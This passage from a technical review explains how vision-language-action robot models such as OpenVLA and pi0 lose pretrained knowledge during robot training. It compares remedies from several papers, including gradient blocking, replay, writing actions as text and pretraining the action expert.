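Here $\tau$ is between 0 and 1, and the expert $f$ learns the direction from the motion to the noise. To generate a motion, it starts from pure noise and follows that direction backwards in a few steps. The expert receives the VLM's features through attention layers, so its gradients flow back into the VLM unless something blocks them.

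### Next-token training also causes forgetting

OpenVLA keeps the VLM's output layer and loss, but it still loses general knowledge. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared it with Prismatic, the VLM it came from, on eight kinds of signs and symbols. Prismatic had to say where the named board was, and OpenVLA had to put a carrot on it. OpenVLA's success rate was 24% on public-information signs and 32% on weather icons, compared with 62% on both for Prismatic. Both models scored 69% on colours. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that robot data teaches colours but contains few signs. The two models took different forms of the test, which may explain part of the gap.

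Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Actions as Language* that OpenVLA scored zero on ten of twelve visual question-answering tests. It scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of one test and 0 on the English version, so some of the zeros probably come from a failure to answer in the expected format.

Kachaev and colleagues also found that the features for "cup", "bottle" and "knife" overlapped in OpenVLA but formed separate clusters in Prismatic. OpenVLA's attention also spread from the relevant object into the background. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA on another 1,400 demonstrations and trained a linear probe on its visual features to distinguish 100 ImageNet classes. The probe's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.5%, a fairly small loss.

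To reduce the damage, they added a term that keeps the model's features similar to those of a frozen image model, C-RADIOv3:

$$L=L_{\text{next token}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}\big(P(h_j),z_j\big)$$

For the $j$th of $k$ image patches, $h_j$ is the robot model's feature vector, $z_j$ is the frozen model's, and $P$ is a fixed mapping between the two. Average success on 13 out-of-distribution tests, with changes such as new objects, textures and starting positions, rose from 54% to 60%. Freezing OpenVLA's image encoder instead reduced success to about 2%.

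The added term raised probe accuracy to 82.1%, higher than before fine-tuning, so it must do more than preserve old features. Some of the benefit probably comes from C-RADIOv3's stronger features. The term restored little of the lost knowledge of signs. Scores rose for colours and shapes, but average success over the eight kinds of symbols increased only from 37% to 39%.

### Writing actions as ordinary text

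If rare tokens are part of the problem, a model could write its motions as ordinary numbers instead. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) made this change to OpenVLA in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*. They also drew half of each training batch from vision-language data, a form of replay, and froze one of OpenVLA's two image encoders while training the other.

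| Success in simulation (%) | Familiar scenes | Background removed | Varied scenes | "Pick can", reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 35.0 | 55.5 | 52.4 | 12.1 |
| With text actions and joint training | 78.2 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 62.5 |
| With the frozen encoder as well | 78.5 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 84.5 |

Text actions and joint training together account for nearly all the gain when the background changes. The frozen encoder adds 3.5 points in varied scenes and 22 points on the reworded instruction about the can. It lowers success by 4 points on a second reworded task, moving one object near another.

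Grover and colleagues measured the effect of text actions separately from that of joint training only in familiar scenes. Text actions alone raised success there from 35% to 50%, and adding them to joint training raised it from 51% to 78%. Text actions seem to make the vision-language data more useful, perhaps because the robot data then uses the same vocabulary.

The original OpenVLA did better with altered backgrounds than in familiar scenes, so much of the improvement may come from better overall performance rather than greater robustness. Similarly, replacing π0's action expert with text actions, together with the other two changes, raised success by 6 to 7 points in both familiar and varied scenes. Tests with reworded instructions give better evidence of robustness. Success at picking up a can stayed at about 84% with the original instruction but rose from 42% to 55% with new wording,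 even though only the original π0 had trained on reworded instructions.

On a real robot, average success over 12 tasks rose from 11% to 25% for OpenVLA and from 9% to 30% for π0. The new versions were slower, and π0's time per action rose from 0.73 to 1.70 seconds.

Hancock and colleagues more cleanly isolated the effect of how actions are worded. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter VLM, with LoRA and wrote every movement as text. They trained a control model the same way but replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten of the VLM's least likely tokens. Both models kept most of their ability to answer questions about images, which suggests that LoRA prevented the forgetting. But when told to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, the text model succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the control in 30%.

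Both models used the next-token loss, so the difference came from how familiar the action tokens were. A model can also keep its general knowledge but fail to use it when acting. The text model took a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of actions and couldn't rotate its gripper, so it was far from practical.

### Blocking the gradient

Driess and colleagues wanted the speed of an action expert without the damage from its gradients. Their method, knowledge insulation, trains the VLM to predict action tokens while the expert learns to produce the same motions as continuous numbers. The expert's attention to the VLM becomes

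$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(Q_a\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{sg}(K_b)\\K_a\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\right)\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{sg}(V_b)\\V_a\end{bmatrix}$$

where $a$ marks the expert's queries, keys and values and $b$ marks those of the VLM. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The expert can still read everything in the VLM, but its errors can't change the VLM's weights. The robot uses only the expert to act, so it stays fast.

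In a kitchen absent from the training data, the robot had to put named items in a drawer. The insulated model did best. With the gradients unblocked, the model had trouble following instructions, and with a frozen VLM it scored 0%. The pretrained features alone weren't enough for control, so the VLM had to learn from the robot data. On a table-clearing task, the original π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to roughly match the insulated model.

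Adding vision-language data to the training mix also helped. With it, models with unblocked gradients could follow instructions well too, and it was especially important for handling unseen objects. The team ran only ten trials per task for each model. On DROID, a public robot benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

*Wiring Matters* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the harm comes from the head itself or from its gradient. They added a head that predicts where the robot's gripper will next touch something, and passed one of the head's internal features to the action expert. These are success rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose Goal tasks depend most on understanding the instruction.

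| Success (%) | All tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra head | 93.1 | 90.6 |
| Extra head, gradients reach the VLM | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| Extra head, gradients blocked | 96.2 | 96.2 |

The head improved the robot's performance when the head's gradients were blocked. Random weights weren't a problem in themselves, since the connection from the head to the action expert worked better with random starting weights than with zeros (96.2% against 93.6%).

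But the action expert's gradients reached the VLM in all these runs, including the best one, so the experiment shows that one extra loss was harmful, but not that gradients from every new module are harmful. An and colleagues trained each version once and ran the unblocked version in an earlier configuration of the same system. The tests also used the kinds of task the model had trained on, so they measure damage to instruction-following more than OOD robustness.

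### Training the expert before connecting it

Another remedy, suggested by LP-FT, is to train the new module before its gradients can reach the pretrained network. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for action experts in *APT*. They argue that an untrained expert learns to ignore language because each demonstration pairs many images with only one instruction, so the image is usually enough to predict the motion. They therefore trained the expert only on images and motions at first, with the VLM frozen, and added instructions in a second stage.

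| Success at picking and placing (%) | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained expert, gradients unblocked | 88 | 56 | 66 | 34 |
| Untrained expert, gradients blocked | 90 | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Pretrained expert, gradients blocked | 96 | 74 | 90 | 62 |
| Pretrained expert, gradients unblocked | 98 | 84 | 92 | 58 |

Pretraining the expert raised average success on the three unseen tests by 26 points with unblocked gradients and 29 points with blocked ones. Blocking gradients lowered the average when the expert was not pretrained, but made little difference overall when it was.

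Blocking the expert's gradients was less useful here than for Driess and colleagues, probably because the VLM had no action-token loss to learn from, so blocking effectively froze the VLM. Pretraining also gave the expert more training, which could explain part of the gain. Still, the results fit the idea that unblocked gradients do less harm once a new module has learned something useful.

### When unblocked gradients help

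Insulation combines blocked gradients with action-token training, so it is hard to tell which one helps. In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained a driving model and two robot-arm models, MolmoAct2 and a rebuilt version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The training data included ordinary vision-language examples in every condition.

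| Progress in simulation (%) | Blocked, with action tokens | Unblocked, with action tokens | Blocked, no action tokens | Unblocked, no action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Robot arm, rebuilt π0.5 | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Robot arm, MolmoAct2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |

Training with unblocked gradients gave better results than blocking them in all six comparisons. Blocking did the most harm in training without action tokens, where the VLM had no direct way to learn which features the expert needed. For both robot arms, the best version had a new module, unblocked gradients and no next-token loss on actions. Of the four versions, this one was the furthest from matching pretraining.

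The team also measured how far predicted driving paths were from the real ones in 273 unusual scenes. Without action tokens, the error was 24% lower with unblocked gradients than with blocked ones. With action tokens, the two versions were about equally accurate. Blocking didn't clearly preserve language ability either. With action tokens, a separate model accepted the driving model's written explanations in 64.7% of ordinary scenes when gradients were blocked and 64.9% when they weren't. In the unusual scenes, the figures were 41.4% and 42.5%.

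These results come from one training run per condition, so small differences may be noise. Training order also matters, since blocking made almost no difference to driving progress (64.8% against 64.6%) when the driving model's VLM learned action tokens before the expert joined. The explanations concern only driving, so they don't show how much other knowledge the VLM kept.

The robotics company X Square Robot also leaves gradients unblocked, and its *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) says blocking them substantially worsened the robot's behaviour. After early training, the flow-matching loss supplied only about 5% of the change to the VLM, and the next-token losses on action tokens and vision-language data supplied the rest. If other models have a similar balance, blocking the action expert's gradients would leave most of the change to the VLM in place.

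Other developers still block the gradients. *LabVLA* (2026), which introduces a model for laboratory robots, reports doing so because flow-matching updates made its VLM worse at following instructions and recognising rare instruments. Developers can also repair a model afterwards. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges the weights of the original VLM and the trained robot model to restore lost language abilities without further training, much as weight averaging does for CLIP.
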